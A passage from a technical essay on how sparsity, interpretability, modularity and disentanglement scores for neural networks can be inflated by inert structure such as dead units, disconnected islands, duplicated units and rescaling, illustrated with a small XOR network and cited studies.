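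Effective sparsity also depends on how one identifies inactive weights. Vysogorets and Kempe treat a weight as inactive if it lies on no path from input to output. Silent units and cancelling pairs lie on such paths, so this test counts them as active. Biases cause the opposite error. The constant unit in the previous section receives nothing from the inputs, so the test counts its outgoing weight of 3 as inactive, but deleting that weight shifts every output by 6 unless the auditor also corrects the output bias.

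### The axiom that rewards added zeros

Counting exact zeros is a crude way to measure sparsity, and there are many alternatives. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen of them. They were interested in signals, such as a sound described by a list of coefficients, one for the strength of each frequency. A signal is sparse if a few coefficients hold most of the energy. This resembles inequality of wealth, so four of their six criteria come from economics. If S(c) is the sparsity of a list c, with all signs ignored, the criteria are:

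- Robin Hood: taking from a larger coefficient and giving to a smaller one lowers S, provided the amount is less than half the gap between them.
- Scaling: multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number leaves S unchanged.
- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to every coefficient lowers S, unless they were all equal.
- Cloning: S(c, c) = S(c), so a second copy of the list changes nothing.
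- Bill Gates: once a coefficient is large enough, making it larger raises S.
- Babies: S(c, 0) > S(c), so adding a coefficient of zero raises S.

The Babies criterion is named for newborns, who own nothing and so make the distribution of wealth less equal. Under this criterion, a network's sparsity score is deficient unless padding the network with zeros inflates it.

Dropping Babies while keeping the rest doesn't work. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure with the Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning properties must also satisfy Babies. Their proof is easy to follow on the list [1, 3]:

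```
[1, 3]                          the original list
[1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3]              same S, by Cloning
[1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0, 0]      higher S, by Robin Hood in reverse
[1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0]              same S, by Scaling (multiply by 2/3)
[1, 3, 0]                       same S, by Cloning
```

The middle step takes everything from the last copy and divides it between the other two in proportion to what they have. The final list is the original with one zero added, and its sparsity is higher.

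Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, satisfied all six criteria. With the N coefficients sorted from smallest to largest, it is:

```
G = 1 - 2 * sum over k of  (c_k / total) * (N - k + 1/2) / N
```

Adding m zeros multiplies 1 − G by N/(N + m), so enough zeros bring the index arbitrarily close to 1. The Hoyer measure came second, failing only the Cloning criterion. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) later applied the six criteria to network weights in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* and proposed the PQ Index, which also meets all six. One version is 1 − (ℓ1/ℓ2)/√d, where d is the number of weights, ℓ1 is the sum of their magnitudes and ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares.

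The table shows several measures for the XOR network, whose weights have magnitudes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The last column is for the network with no dead units and with h2 rescaled as in the previous section, using c = 10.

| Measure | Original | 4 dead units | 18 dead units | h2 rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gini index | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
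| Hoyer measure | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| PQ Index | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| ℓ2/ℓ1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Kurtosis | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Number of nonzero weights | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Gini, Hoyer and PQ, the measures that do best on the six criteria, all fail the padding test badly. The ratio ℓ2/ℓ1 and kurtosis (the sum of fourth powers divided by the squared sum of squares) pass it for all-zero units, and Hurley and Rickard mark them down for that reason. Both fail the rescaling test, which the Scaling criterion doesn't cover because it only considers multiplying every weight by the same number. The count of nonzero weights passes every test in the table, though a silent unit with nonzero weights would increase it.

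Babies, the requirement that adding zeros must raise a sparsity score, is reasonable for signals. The list of frequencies is usually settled before anyone records the sound, so a zero is a finding that the sound has no energy at that frequency. If two sounds put the same energy into three frequencies, but one analysis covers ten frequencies and the other covers a hundred, the energy in the second is concentrated in a smaller share of the frequencies it could have occupied.

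In a network, whoever builds it decides how many units to attach. A zero on a dead unit only shows that someone attached a dead unit. A score for networks should count only the zeros between working units, but no measure that sees only a list of weights can do this. The XOR network with one dead unit has the weights 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0 and 0, ignoring signs. So does this network:

```
y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) - 2*ReLU(x1 - 0.5)
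```

All three hidden units in this network affect the output when the inputs range from 0 to 1, and each uses only one of the two inputs. A sparsity of 33 percent is therefore correct for this network, whereas the padded XOR network should score 0. Every measure in the table gives the two networks the same score because their lists are the same. To distinguish them, a score must take into account which units each weight connects and whether those units affect the output.

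Diao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by computing the PQ Index only over the weights their pruning algorithm hasn't yet pruned, which excludes the zeros created by pruning. The index can therefore fall while the share of zeros rises. They expected the index to fall at first as redundant small weights disappear, then rise, then fall again as the network stops working, and their experiments showed this pattern.

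They also use the index to derive a minimum number of weights to keep, which is more useful to an auditor than the index itself because adding zeros raises the index but not the minimum. With the version above and their recommended setting, the minimum is d·(1 − PQ)². Substituting the formula for the index cancels d and leaves (ℓ1/ℓ2)². For the XOR network this is 49/9, or about 5.4, with or without dead units. But rescaling h2 still lowers the minimum to about 2.7.

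### Scores that count the share of parts explained

The same denominator problem arises in scores that measure how much of a network a person or a language model can explain, and zeros can affect these scores even more.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated their search for when single weights matter. For each weight, they collect the places in a text where deleting it changes the model's predictions most, then ask a language model to write a short Python test that identifies such places. Restoring the weight only where the test applies should recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else should recover at most 25 percent. The test may apply to no more than half of the text. Their strictest rate counts only weights whose tests hold up reliably across ten fresh samples of text.

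They measured this for nonzero weights in the feed-forward blocks of four models. The last column below also includes the zero weights, assuming that every zero counts as explained and that the tested weights are typical.

| Model | Weights that are zero | Nonzero weights explained | All weights explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | about 99% | 15.0% | 99.15% |
| Sparse, short stories | about 98% | 9.6% | 98.19% |
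| Dense, short stories | none | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | none | 0.4% | 0.4% |

For the Python model, the zeros contribute 99 points to the total and the explained nonzero weights contribute 0.15, which is less than the possible rounding error in "about 99%". If the method had explained none of the nonzero weights, the total would still have been 99 percent. A much looser check, which scores each description on the same text that produced it, raises the share of nonzero weights explained from 15.0 to 37.3 percent, but raises the total only from 99.15 to 99.37 percent.

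Padding would inflate a dense model's score too. If someone attached 99 all-zero units to each unit in Pythia-70m's feed-forward blocks, about 99.0 percent of the weights there would count as explained. The sparse Python model's rate is almost forty times Pythia's on nonzero weights, but its lead over the padded Pythia would be 0.15 percentage points if zero weights were counted too.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rightly leave the zeros out of their rates, but they count them again in their conclusion when they remark that "the great majority of parameters" in the sparse models have explanations. This is true, but it follows from the sparsity alone. Separating zeros between working neurons from zeros on dead ones would be more informative.

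Readers should also check which rate they are quoting. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for the sparse models, which matches none of the three sets of rates in its results. Another abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, appears to describe the same study and gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These match the rates from a single fresh sample of text. The stricter rates are lower and have a wider gap between sparse and dense models.

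Leaving out the zeros doesn't deal with inert weights that are not zero. For such a weight there is no lost performance to recover, so the score is zero divided by zero, or in practice one tiny numerical error divided by another, which can give any value. Repeated testing on fresh text should remove most of the weights that pass by chance, which then count as unexplained. Adding enough silent units to double the number of nonzero weights would therefore lower the Python model's rate from 15 to about 7.5 percent, without making the working weights any harder to understand.

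Many real weights are close to this condition. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in the story model that responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights. They analysed the 20 with the strongest effects and left out the other 66, whose effects were too small to measure on their sample. If all 20 had passed, the neuron would be 100 percent explained as a share of the weights analysed, but 23 percent explained as a share of all nonzero incoming weights. They report what they left out, so a reader can calculate both figures.

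A better approach, which they also use, is to group weights by how much the model's loss changes when each is removed. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects have reliable explanations. Removing the weights of silent or unread units doesn't change the loss, so these weights fall into the lowest group and can't dilute the others. Cancelling pairs can still land in the higher groups, because removing either member alone has a large effect.

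### Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into simpler pieces. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the model layer it is trained on, and it learns to reconstruct that layer's activity with only a few hidden units active at a time. Researchers call the hidden units latents and the full set a dictionary. They hope that each latent stands for something recognisable. A dead latent never activates, so it is a silent unit as defined above, and removing it doesn't change any reconstruction.

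Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, of which 4,000 never activate on the test data. On average, 60 are active at a time. Of the 6,000 live latents, 3,000 have a good description. Now suppose someone adds 90,000 more dead latents.

| Score | 10,000 latents | 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Average number active | 60 | 60 |
| Average share active | 0.6% | 0.06% |
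| Interpretable, dead latents left out | 50% | 50% |
| Interpretable, dead latents counted as failures | 30% | 3% |
| Interpretable, dead latents counted as explained | 70% | 97% |

The padded autoencoder's nominal dictionary is now ten times larger, but it has the same number of live latents, so it doesn't break down the model's activity any more finely. The average number of active latents is a safe measure of sparsity because dead latents add nothing to it. Dividing that average by the dictionary size makes the padded autoencoder look ten times sparser than the original.

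The share of interpretable latents depends on how the scoring pipeline treats dead ones. Counting them as explained would be like counting zero weights as explained. A pipeline that describes each latent from the passages that activate it most strongly has no passages for a dead latent, so it will probably skip it. Skipping dead latents is right for this score, but it hides the waste if the report gives only the percentage. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of latents trained, the number that ever activated and the number scored. If the last two differ, the pipeline has applied another filter. For example, requiring a minimum number of activating passages would also remove latents that rarely activate. These may be harder to describe, so excluding them could raise the score.

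Copied latents can still inflate the score after dead latents are dropped. With ReLU, one can split a latent's incoming weights and bias evenly between two copies, much as the previous section did with h2. Each copy is active exactly when the original was, so the same description fits both. Doing this to the 3,000 interpretable latents in the example gives 6,000 interpretable latents out of 9,000 live ones, which raises the score from 50 to 67 percent and leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The average number of active latents also rises, which might reveal the copying. The method doesn't work in general for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the most active latents, because the copies can displace other latents. To catch the copies, the auditor has to merge latents that always activate in the same proportion before counting them.

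## Testing modularity scores

Inert structure can easily raise a modularity score, because a group of units that does nothing needs no connection to the rest of the network and so can form a completely separate module.

### Three scores on the XOR network

Filan and colleagues use the normalised cut, or n-cut. For a given division of the graph into clusters, it adds up one term per cluster:

```
n-cut = sum over clusters of  cut / vol
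```

Here cut is the total weight of the edges that leave the cluster, and vol is the total weight of the edges at each unit, summed over the cluster's units, so an edge between two of them counts twice. A lower n-cut means a more modular network, and 0 means that no edge runs between clusters. The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is the probability of picking an edge that leaves the cluster, if one picks a cluster at random and then picks an edge at one of its units, with heavier edges more likely.

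The XOR graph has five nodes and a total edge weight of 7. There are 15 ways to split it into two clusters, and the best puts h2 and y in one and x1, x2 and h1 in the other. Three edges of weight 1 cross between them, and each cluster has a vol of 7:

```
n-cut = 3/7 + 3/7 = 6/7, or about 0.86
```

An identity layer between the hidden units and the output lowers the n-cut to 0.45. The best split now separates k1, k2 and y from the other four nodes. Only two edges cross it, each of weight 1, and the volumes of the two sides are 8 and 10, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/10. Further identity layers lengthen the two parallel wires, which increases the volumes but not the cut. Ten layers give an n-cut of about 0.15, and a hundred give about 0.02.

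Adding the island from the earlier section (unit a, which always equals 1, and unit b, which takes a as input with a weight of 9) lowers the n-cut to 0, because the island is one cluster, the working network is the other, and nothing connects them. An n-cut of 0 is a perfect score, but the network still computes XOR with the same two hidden units.

Newman's Q compares the weight inside clusters with the weight one would expect there if the edges were placed at random:

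```
Q = sum over clusters of  inside/total - (vol/(2*total))^2
```

"Inside" is the weight of the edges within the cluster, and "total" is the weight of all edges in the graph. A higher score means the graph is more modular. Putting every node in one cluster gives 0, and g equal clusters can reach at most 1 − 1/g, so the limit for two is 0.5.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, wanted a score that they could optimise during training and that would punish large weights between clusters most heavily. They use the share of squared weight that falls inside clusters:

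```
C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)
```

They compute C for one weight matrix at a time, after dividing its input and output units into k clusters of equal size. Random weights then score about 1/k. Equal sizes matter because C does not penalize uneven clusters and would reach 1 if every unit were in one cluster.

The table gives all three scores for the XOR network, using the two clusters with the lowest n-cut and, for C, all the weights in the network.

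| Network | n-cut | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Identity layer added | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Identity layer and island added | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| h2 rescaled by 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| h2 rescaled by 0.1 and h1 by 10 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Q is partly protected against small islands because its second term favours clusters of similar weight. An island with an internal weight of 1 instead of 9 would still bring the n-cut to 0, but would raise Q only from 0.27 to 0.30. Someone padding the network on purpose can choose a weight of 9, which matches the total weight of the working network. With nine such islands and ten clusters, Q would be 0.9.

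For C, the effect of padding depends only on how much squared weight the padding adds. Let S be the total squared weight before padding, so that C·S of it lies inside clusters. If the new inert weights all lie inside clusters and their squares sum to T, both the inside weight and the total grow by T:

```
new C = (C*S + T) / (S + T)
```

With C = 0.6, S = 1 and T = 3, the score rises to 3.6/4 = 0.9. To produce this rise, the auditor can add an unread unit to one of the clusters and give it a single incoming weight, about 1.73 times the square root of S, from a unit in the same cluster. The unit is inert because its outgoing weights are zero, but those weights are in the next matrix, so they don't affect a score computed from this matrix alone.

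### Disconnected groups in trained networks

Filan and colleagues leave out every neuron whose weights are all zero, noting that pruning often produces such neurons and that they have "no functional role in the network". Their clustering algorithm required this, but it also means that all-zero units can't affect the n-cut. An island stays in the graph, though, because its units have nonzero weights to each other.

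Islands can also arise in training, as they apparently did in the networks that Filan and colleagues discarded for having n-cuts near zero. The researchers divided each network into 12 clusters, so the n-cut was a sum of 12 terms. The sum is near zero only if every term is, so about 11 groups must have become disconnected from the main part of the network. One or two disconnected groups would have lowered the n-cut moderately and probably gone unnoticed.

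One can estimate that amount from their own results. They trained image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on handwritten digits, pruned 90 percent of the weights, and measured the n-cut with several numbers of clusters. An island takes up one cluster and adds 0 to the sum, so the rest of the network is scored as if it had one cluster fewer. If the algorithm gives each island its own cluster, the scores would be:

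| Islands added | Clusters left for the network | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8.88 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.14 |
| 5 | 7 | 4.56 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

An island needs only two neurons, so 22 inert neurons would be enough to give a network with 1,024 hidden neurons a perfect score. For comparison, the most effective training method Filan and colleagues tried on these classifiers lowered the score from 8.88 to 5.75. It started the network with stronger weights inside ten preset groups.

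Some of the scores Filan and colleagues report may already contain this effect. Small convolutional networks trained on the digits with a penalty on squared weights had an n-cut of 8.05 before pruning, much lower than the 10.69 of networks trained without the penalty. After pruning, their n-cut was 10.75, the highest in that comparison. We would expect this if the penalty had left small groups almost detached and pruning had then removed their last weights, dropping them from the graph. Filan and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they conclude that such penalties sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable networks".

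Requiring balanced clusters would not solve the problem. Filan and colleagues describe the clusterings in the networks they discarded as extremely unbalanced, but in the XOR example the island and the working network each have a vol of 18. The path test from the previous section would help more because it removes islands, but it leaves identity layers in place.

### Rescaling

Rescaling changes all three scores without adding a unit. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of h2 by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the edges into h2 now have weights of 0.1 and the edge out has a weight of 20. The total weight between the two clusters falls from 3 to 1.2, and the n-cut is 1.2/41.2 + 1.2/5.2, or about 0.26. Also rescaling h1 in the opposite direction lowers the n-cut to about 0.015.

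Filan and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained networks to have a low n-cut. They realised that a ReLU network could lower its n-cut by rescaling, which would not make it "any more modular in any real sense". So after each training step, they worked forward through the layers, scaling each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias to a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of √2. They scaled the unit's outgoing weights to compensate, so that the network's function stayed the same.

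In the XOR network, h1 already has a norm of √2. The norm of h2 is √3, so its incoming weights become 0.82 and its outgoing weight −2.45. The n-cut is then 0.75 for this network and for the rescaled versions in the table, because the procedure turns them all into the same network. An auditor can therefore apply the procedure before computing any of the three scores. Filan and colleagues describe it only for networks trained with their n-cut penalty, and their general definition of the n-cut uses the weights as they are. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, an earlier version of the study from 2020, correctly notes that the n-cut doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, but it can still change when individual units are rescaled.

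Normalising each unit's incoming weights without adjusting its outgoing ones does not fully cancel a rescaling. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) scales each unit's incoming weights to a norm of 1 before looking for clusters. This cancels a change to h2's incoming weights. But rescaling h2 also changes the incoming weights of the output unit y, from 1 and 2 to 1 and 20, ignoring signs. Normalising gives 0.45 and 0.89 before the rescaling and 0.05 and 1.00 after it, so the rescaling still affects the normalised weights in the next layer.

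### The shuffled-weight baseline

Any uneven set of weights will produce some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each network with 50 copies, randomly shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in each copy. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, its modularity can't come merely from its sparsity or the sizes of its weights. Large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, passed this test, although often by small margins. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffled copies averaged 4.185.

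The baseline doesn't correct for an island, however. An island makes the network look more modular than its shuffles, because shuffling scatters the island's weights over the whole layer and usually reconnects it to the rest of the network. One can count every possible shuffle of the XOR network with an identity layer. Before the island is added, no shuffle has a higher n-cut than the network itself, so the network shows no modularity beyond chance. After the island is added, about 96 percent of the shuffles have a higher n-cut than the network, and the other 4 percent tie with the network at 0.

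The effect would be larger in a real network. The pruned digit classifiers had an average n-cut of 8.88. Their shuffles averaged 9.18 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the trained networks were about 10 standard deviations below their baseline. Adding two islands would lower the n-cut to about 7.14. The four extra neurons should hardly affect the shuffles, so the gap would grow to about 66 standard deviations.

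Dead units distort the baseline in the other direction. Filan and colleagues drop them from the graph, but the shuffle as they describe it uses the whole weight matrix, including the zeros of dead units. In the original XOR network, every shuffle gives an n-cut of 0.86. Adding one all-zero hidden unit leaves the network's own n-cut at 0.86, but 84 of the 90 possible shuffles now give a lower n-cut, because spreading the same weights over more units makes the graph easier to cut. The auditor should therefore delete dead units before shuffling.

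The baseline can also be misleading without padding. When Filan and colleagues trained the digit classifiers with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and then pruned them, the networks had an n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled versions averaged 2.72. The shuffled networks therefore scored as far more modular than the trained ones. This is probably because the penalty left a few large weights among many tiny ones, and scattering the large weights at random left some groups of units almost cut off from the rest.

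A stricter shuffle moves only the nonzero weights among their existing positions, so the pattern of connections stays fixed. Filan and colleagues tried this on some of their pruned networks, which still had lower n-cuts than the shuffled copies. An island stays disconnected under this shuffle, so it lowers the n-cut of every shuffled copy too, and the comparison is fair again. But this test is easy to evade. Suppose the auditor gives unit a in the XOR island incoming weights of 0.01 from both inputs. The island is still inert because nothing outside it uses its output, and the n-cut is about 0.002. Shuffling the nonzero weights has only a 1 in 15 chance of leaving both small weights in place. Otherwise, a larger weight connects the island to the inputs, which raises the shuffled copy's n-cut and makes the padded network appear unusually modular again.

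### Does structural modularity predict specialisation?

Once an auditor has removed all the padding and standardised the scale of every unit, the score describes the wiring of the working network. But an analyst usually wants to know whether the modules do different jobs.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, designed a task in which they should. Their network has two modules of 100 neurons, each densely connected inside, and each module receives a picture of one handwritten digit. The network has to name one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether both are odd or both even. Each module can therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even. The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. If one counts connections and ignores their weights, Q has a simple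 form:

```
Q = (1 - p) / (2*(1 + p))
```

They measured specialisation in three ways. First, they retrained only the last step of a module, after a bottleneck of five neurons, and tested how well it could name each digit. Second, they searched for the 5 percent of weights that best identified a digit and counted how many lay in each module. Third, they checked how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed. They computed a score from each measure between −1 and 1, where 1 means that a module deals only with its own digit.

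Specialisation increased with Q on all three measures, but mostly near the top of the range. On the retraining and activity measures, it began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5. At that point, fewer than 1 percent of the possible connections between the modules were left. The measure based on selecting weights rose earlier, but only slightly until Q was about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35, which most people would call highly modular, could still have almost no specialisation.

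In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) got a similar result with modules of 25 neurons and a measure based on ablation. They also found influences other than wiring. Modules specialised more when they had few neurons, when each received only its own digit, and when the two digits were statistically independent, and none of these conditions affects Q.

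The threshold shouldn't be applied to other networks. One percent of the connections between two modules of 100 neurons is still 100 connections in each direction, which is plenty for a one-bit message. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the threshold might change if the modules had to exchange more information. For an auditor, the important finding is that the relation between Q and specialisation can be extremely nonlinear, so networks can differ greatly in Q but barely in specialisation, or the reverse.

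Padding can inflate Q further. At p = 0.11, Q is about 0.40. Suppose each module gains 270 neurons that receive connections from every neuron in their module, including each other, but send none to the original neurons. This adds about 200,000 connections within modules and none between them, raising Q to 0.49. The network crosses the apparent threshold even though the original 200 neurons do exactly what they did before.

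Golechha and colleagues trained networks to have a high C, which ordinary training had not produced. After ordinary training, a network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection had a C of 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 for random weights. The language model Pythia-70m also started at 0.60 with two clusters, and reached 0.98 after two rounds of fine-tuning with C added to the training objective. With four clusters, its C rose from 0.24, slightly below the random level, to 0.97.

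The resulting modules were no more specialised than arbitrary groups of units in ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the researchers switched off one cluster at a time, or all clusters but one, and recorded the accuracy for each class. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the network trained without C also specialised in particular classes. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by topic with or without the modular training. The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. According to the main text, one chart shows that for most examples, only one or two of the modular model's clusters can handle the example. But according to an appendix, the chart counts the clusters that fail, which would mean that usually two or three can.

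Golechha and colleagues found smaller circuits in the modular network. For each CIFAR-10 class, they repeatedly removed connections that made no difference to that class, then counted the remaining parameters. The ordinary network's circuits had 61 percent more parameters on average, so the modular network's were about 38 percent smaller. The removal of connections between clusters during training can't fully explain this difference, because those connections make up only about 1 percent of the network's 271,424 parameters. (The paper counts 1,024 of them, but four equal clusters in a layer of 64 by 64 weights would give 3,072.) Circuit size is also a better measure than C for an auditor, since the procedure deletes inert parts before counting. However, the paper reports circuit size as a fraction of the whole model, and padding would shrink that fraction. The comparison is fair here because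 both networks have the same number of parameters.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, later trained image classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes and divided one layer into four modules. They measured how much knowing which module is most active reveals about the class of the image, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39. Networks trained with the method of Golechha and colleagues scored 0.049 and ordinary networks 0.036, a difference within the variation between training runs. Their own method, which puts no constraint on the weights, scored 0.649. It lets only the most active module pass on its output and trains the modules to share the images evenly.

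The ablation results are less clear-cut. Each class was assigned to its most active module, and the modules were then removed one by one. In the network trained for a high C, removing a module reduced accuracy by 37.4 percentage points on its own classes and 15.5 points on the others. In the ordinary network, the losses were 32.2 and 21.6 points. Training for structure therefore roughly doubled the difference between the two losses. But it also made the division of classes less even, equivalent to an equal split among about 2.5 modules instead of 3.4. Structural training may have had some effect on specialisation, but it did not produce four modules with separate jobs.

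A low modularity score is also weak evidence that a network lacks modules. Saha and colleagues tested language models as well as the recurrent networks described earlier. In the language models, syntax and semantics rely on overlapping populations of neurons, but ablating the right combinations of neurons can still disrupt one without the other.

### Scores based on activity and effects

An alternative is to cluster units by what they do. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) computed Q from the similarity between units instead of from the weights. They counted two units as similar if they respond alike to the inputs ("upstream" measures) or if changes in their activity have similar effects on the output or the loss ("downstream" measures).

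They applied eight variants to 249 small digit classifiers. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but clusters of one type had little to do with clusters of the other. An activity-based score therefore has to state which side of a unit it looks at. The two types also react to different kinds of padding:

| Padding | Can move a score based on weights | On upstream activity | On downstream effects |
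|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero units | no | no | no |
| Unread units | yes | yes | no |
| Silent units | yes | no | yes |
| Constant islands | yes | no | no |
| Duplicates | yes | yes | yes |
| Cancelling pairs | yes | yes | yes |

An unread unit can respond to the inputs normally, but changing its activity has no effect on the output. A silent unit never varies, so it shows no similarity on an upstream measure. But its outgoing weight is nonzero, so activating it would change the output, and a downstream measure based on derivatives picks up this effect. Requiring a unit to count on both the upstream and downstream measures would exclude unread and silent units, but not duplicates or cancelling pairs.

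Duplicating units can create modules in a network that had none. If every pair among ten units has a similarity of 0.05, the highest possible Q is 0. Duplicating each unit and splitting its outgoing weights between the copies gives every unit a similarity of 1 with its copy and 0.05 with the rest. The ten pairs then form ten clusters, and the highest possible Q rises to at least 0.43.

Training can produce this kind of padding too. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised Q more than any other method Lange and colleagues tried, although they had predicted it would lower Q. They attribute the increase to units becoming near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off, and remark that this duplication has little to do with the usual meaning of a module. They suggest that the same process may explain one of the most consistent findings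 in the study by Filan and colleagues, that dropout lowered the n-cut.

Some papers report both structural and activity-based scores. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes one Q from a network's connections and another from the correlations between its neurons. A constant island would raise only the structural Q, so a structural Q much higher than the activity-based Q would be a reason to look for an island.

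Another approach is to treat clusters only as candidate modules and test them by intervening on the network. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a follow-up to the work on clusterability, does this with clusters found from the weights. It compares the damage from removing a cluster with the damage from removing a random group of units, and reports evidence of specialisation in a range of networks. Removing an island does no damage, so this comparison would expose it. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) freezes the trained weights and learns which of them a particular subtask needs, without clustering units. It penalises each weight kept, so most inert weights should drop out.

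Removal tests can overturn a result that has already passed a statistical baseline. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, clustered the attention heads of three language models by when they focus strongly on some part of the text. In OLMoE, a model that activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text, the clusters matched known types of heads about three standard deviations better than random divisions of the data would predict. But removing the best candidate group slightly improved the model's predictions. In the other two models, removing the chosen groups did more damage than removing random groups of the same size. Not all of that evidence is strong, since Xu used only five random groups for each comparison, and in one test the model got just 1 percent of the answers right before anything was removed.

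## Testing disentanglement scores

A disentanglement score compares a network's internal variables with known properties of the data, but doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses those variables. An unused variable can therefore count as much as one that the whole computation depends on, and adding two unused variables can raise a mediocre score to a perfect one.

### Factors, codes and formulas

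To score a network, one runs n examples with known factors, such as colour or size, through it, records the codes (the internal variables), and measures how strongly each of the L codes relates to each of the K factors. The main scores are:

```
MCC        = average over factors of  |correlation of the factor with its matched code|
MIG        = average over factors of  (I_1 - I_2) / H
DCI-D      = sum over codes of        weight * (1 - entropy of its importances, log base K)
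Modularity = average over codes of    1 - (sum of I^2 for the other factors) / ((K-1) * I_max^2)
```

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each factor with a different code, choosing the matches that give the highest total correlation. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from two fields that try to recover the factors behind data and found that 25 used MCC, far more than used any other score.

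The mutual information gap (MIG) for a factor is (I_1 − I_2)/H. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable narrows down another. I_1 and I_2 are the highest and second-highest mutual information between the factor and any code, and H is the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify it. A large gap means that only one code carries the factor.

DCI is a set of three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Computing them requires training a probe, a separate model that predicts the factors from the codes, and measuring how important each code is to each prediction. For disentanglement, a code scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average across codes, weighted by each code's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor,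 with logarithms to base L, the number of codes. A factor scores 1 if only one code matters for predicting it and 0 if all L codes matter equally. Informativeness is the probe's accuracy.

The modularity score also rates each code, but it uses mutual information instead of a probe. It is unrelated to graph clustering. I_max is the code's highest mutual information with any factor. Unlike DCI-D, the modularity score is an unweighted average over codes.

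### A worked example

Take two independent factors, z1 and z2, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. A network stores them as their normalised sum and difference:

```
c1 = (z1 + z2) / sqrt(2)
c2 = (z1 - z2) / sqrt(2)
```

Ignoring signs, each code has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71. Each code also carries half a bit of information about each factor. For example, c1 is nonzero half the time, which determines both factors, and 0 otherwise, which leaves z1 equally likely to be −1 or 1. Since these amounts are equal, the MIG and the modularity score are 0. A probe needs both codes equally to predict each factor, so DCI-D and completeness are also 0.

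If we add two codes, u1 = z1 and u2 = z2, with outgoing weights of zero, the output stays the same for every input because everything downstream still depends only on c1 and c2. But each factor now has a code equal to it, so the MCC rises to 1.0.

The same trick works on the XOR network. Its MCC over the four binary inputs is 0.64, with the two inputs as factors and h1 and h2 as codes. Adding two unread units, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), raises the MCC to 1.0.

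The table shows how each kind of padding affects the mixed codes c1 and c2, and a network that stores z1 and z2 separately. It assumes that the probe relies on the most useful codes and splits importance evenly among equally useful ones, and that the modularity score counts a dead code as 0.

| Codes | MCC | MIG | DCI-D | Completeness | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
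| c1, c2 and two dead codes | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c1, c2 and a copy of each | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c1, c2 and unread z1, z2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| z1, z2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
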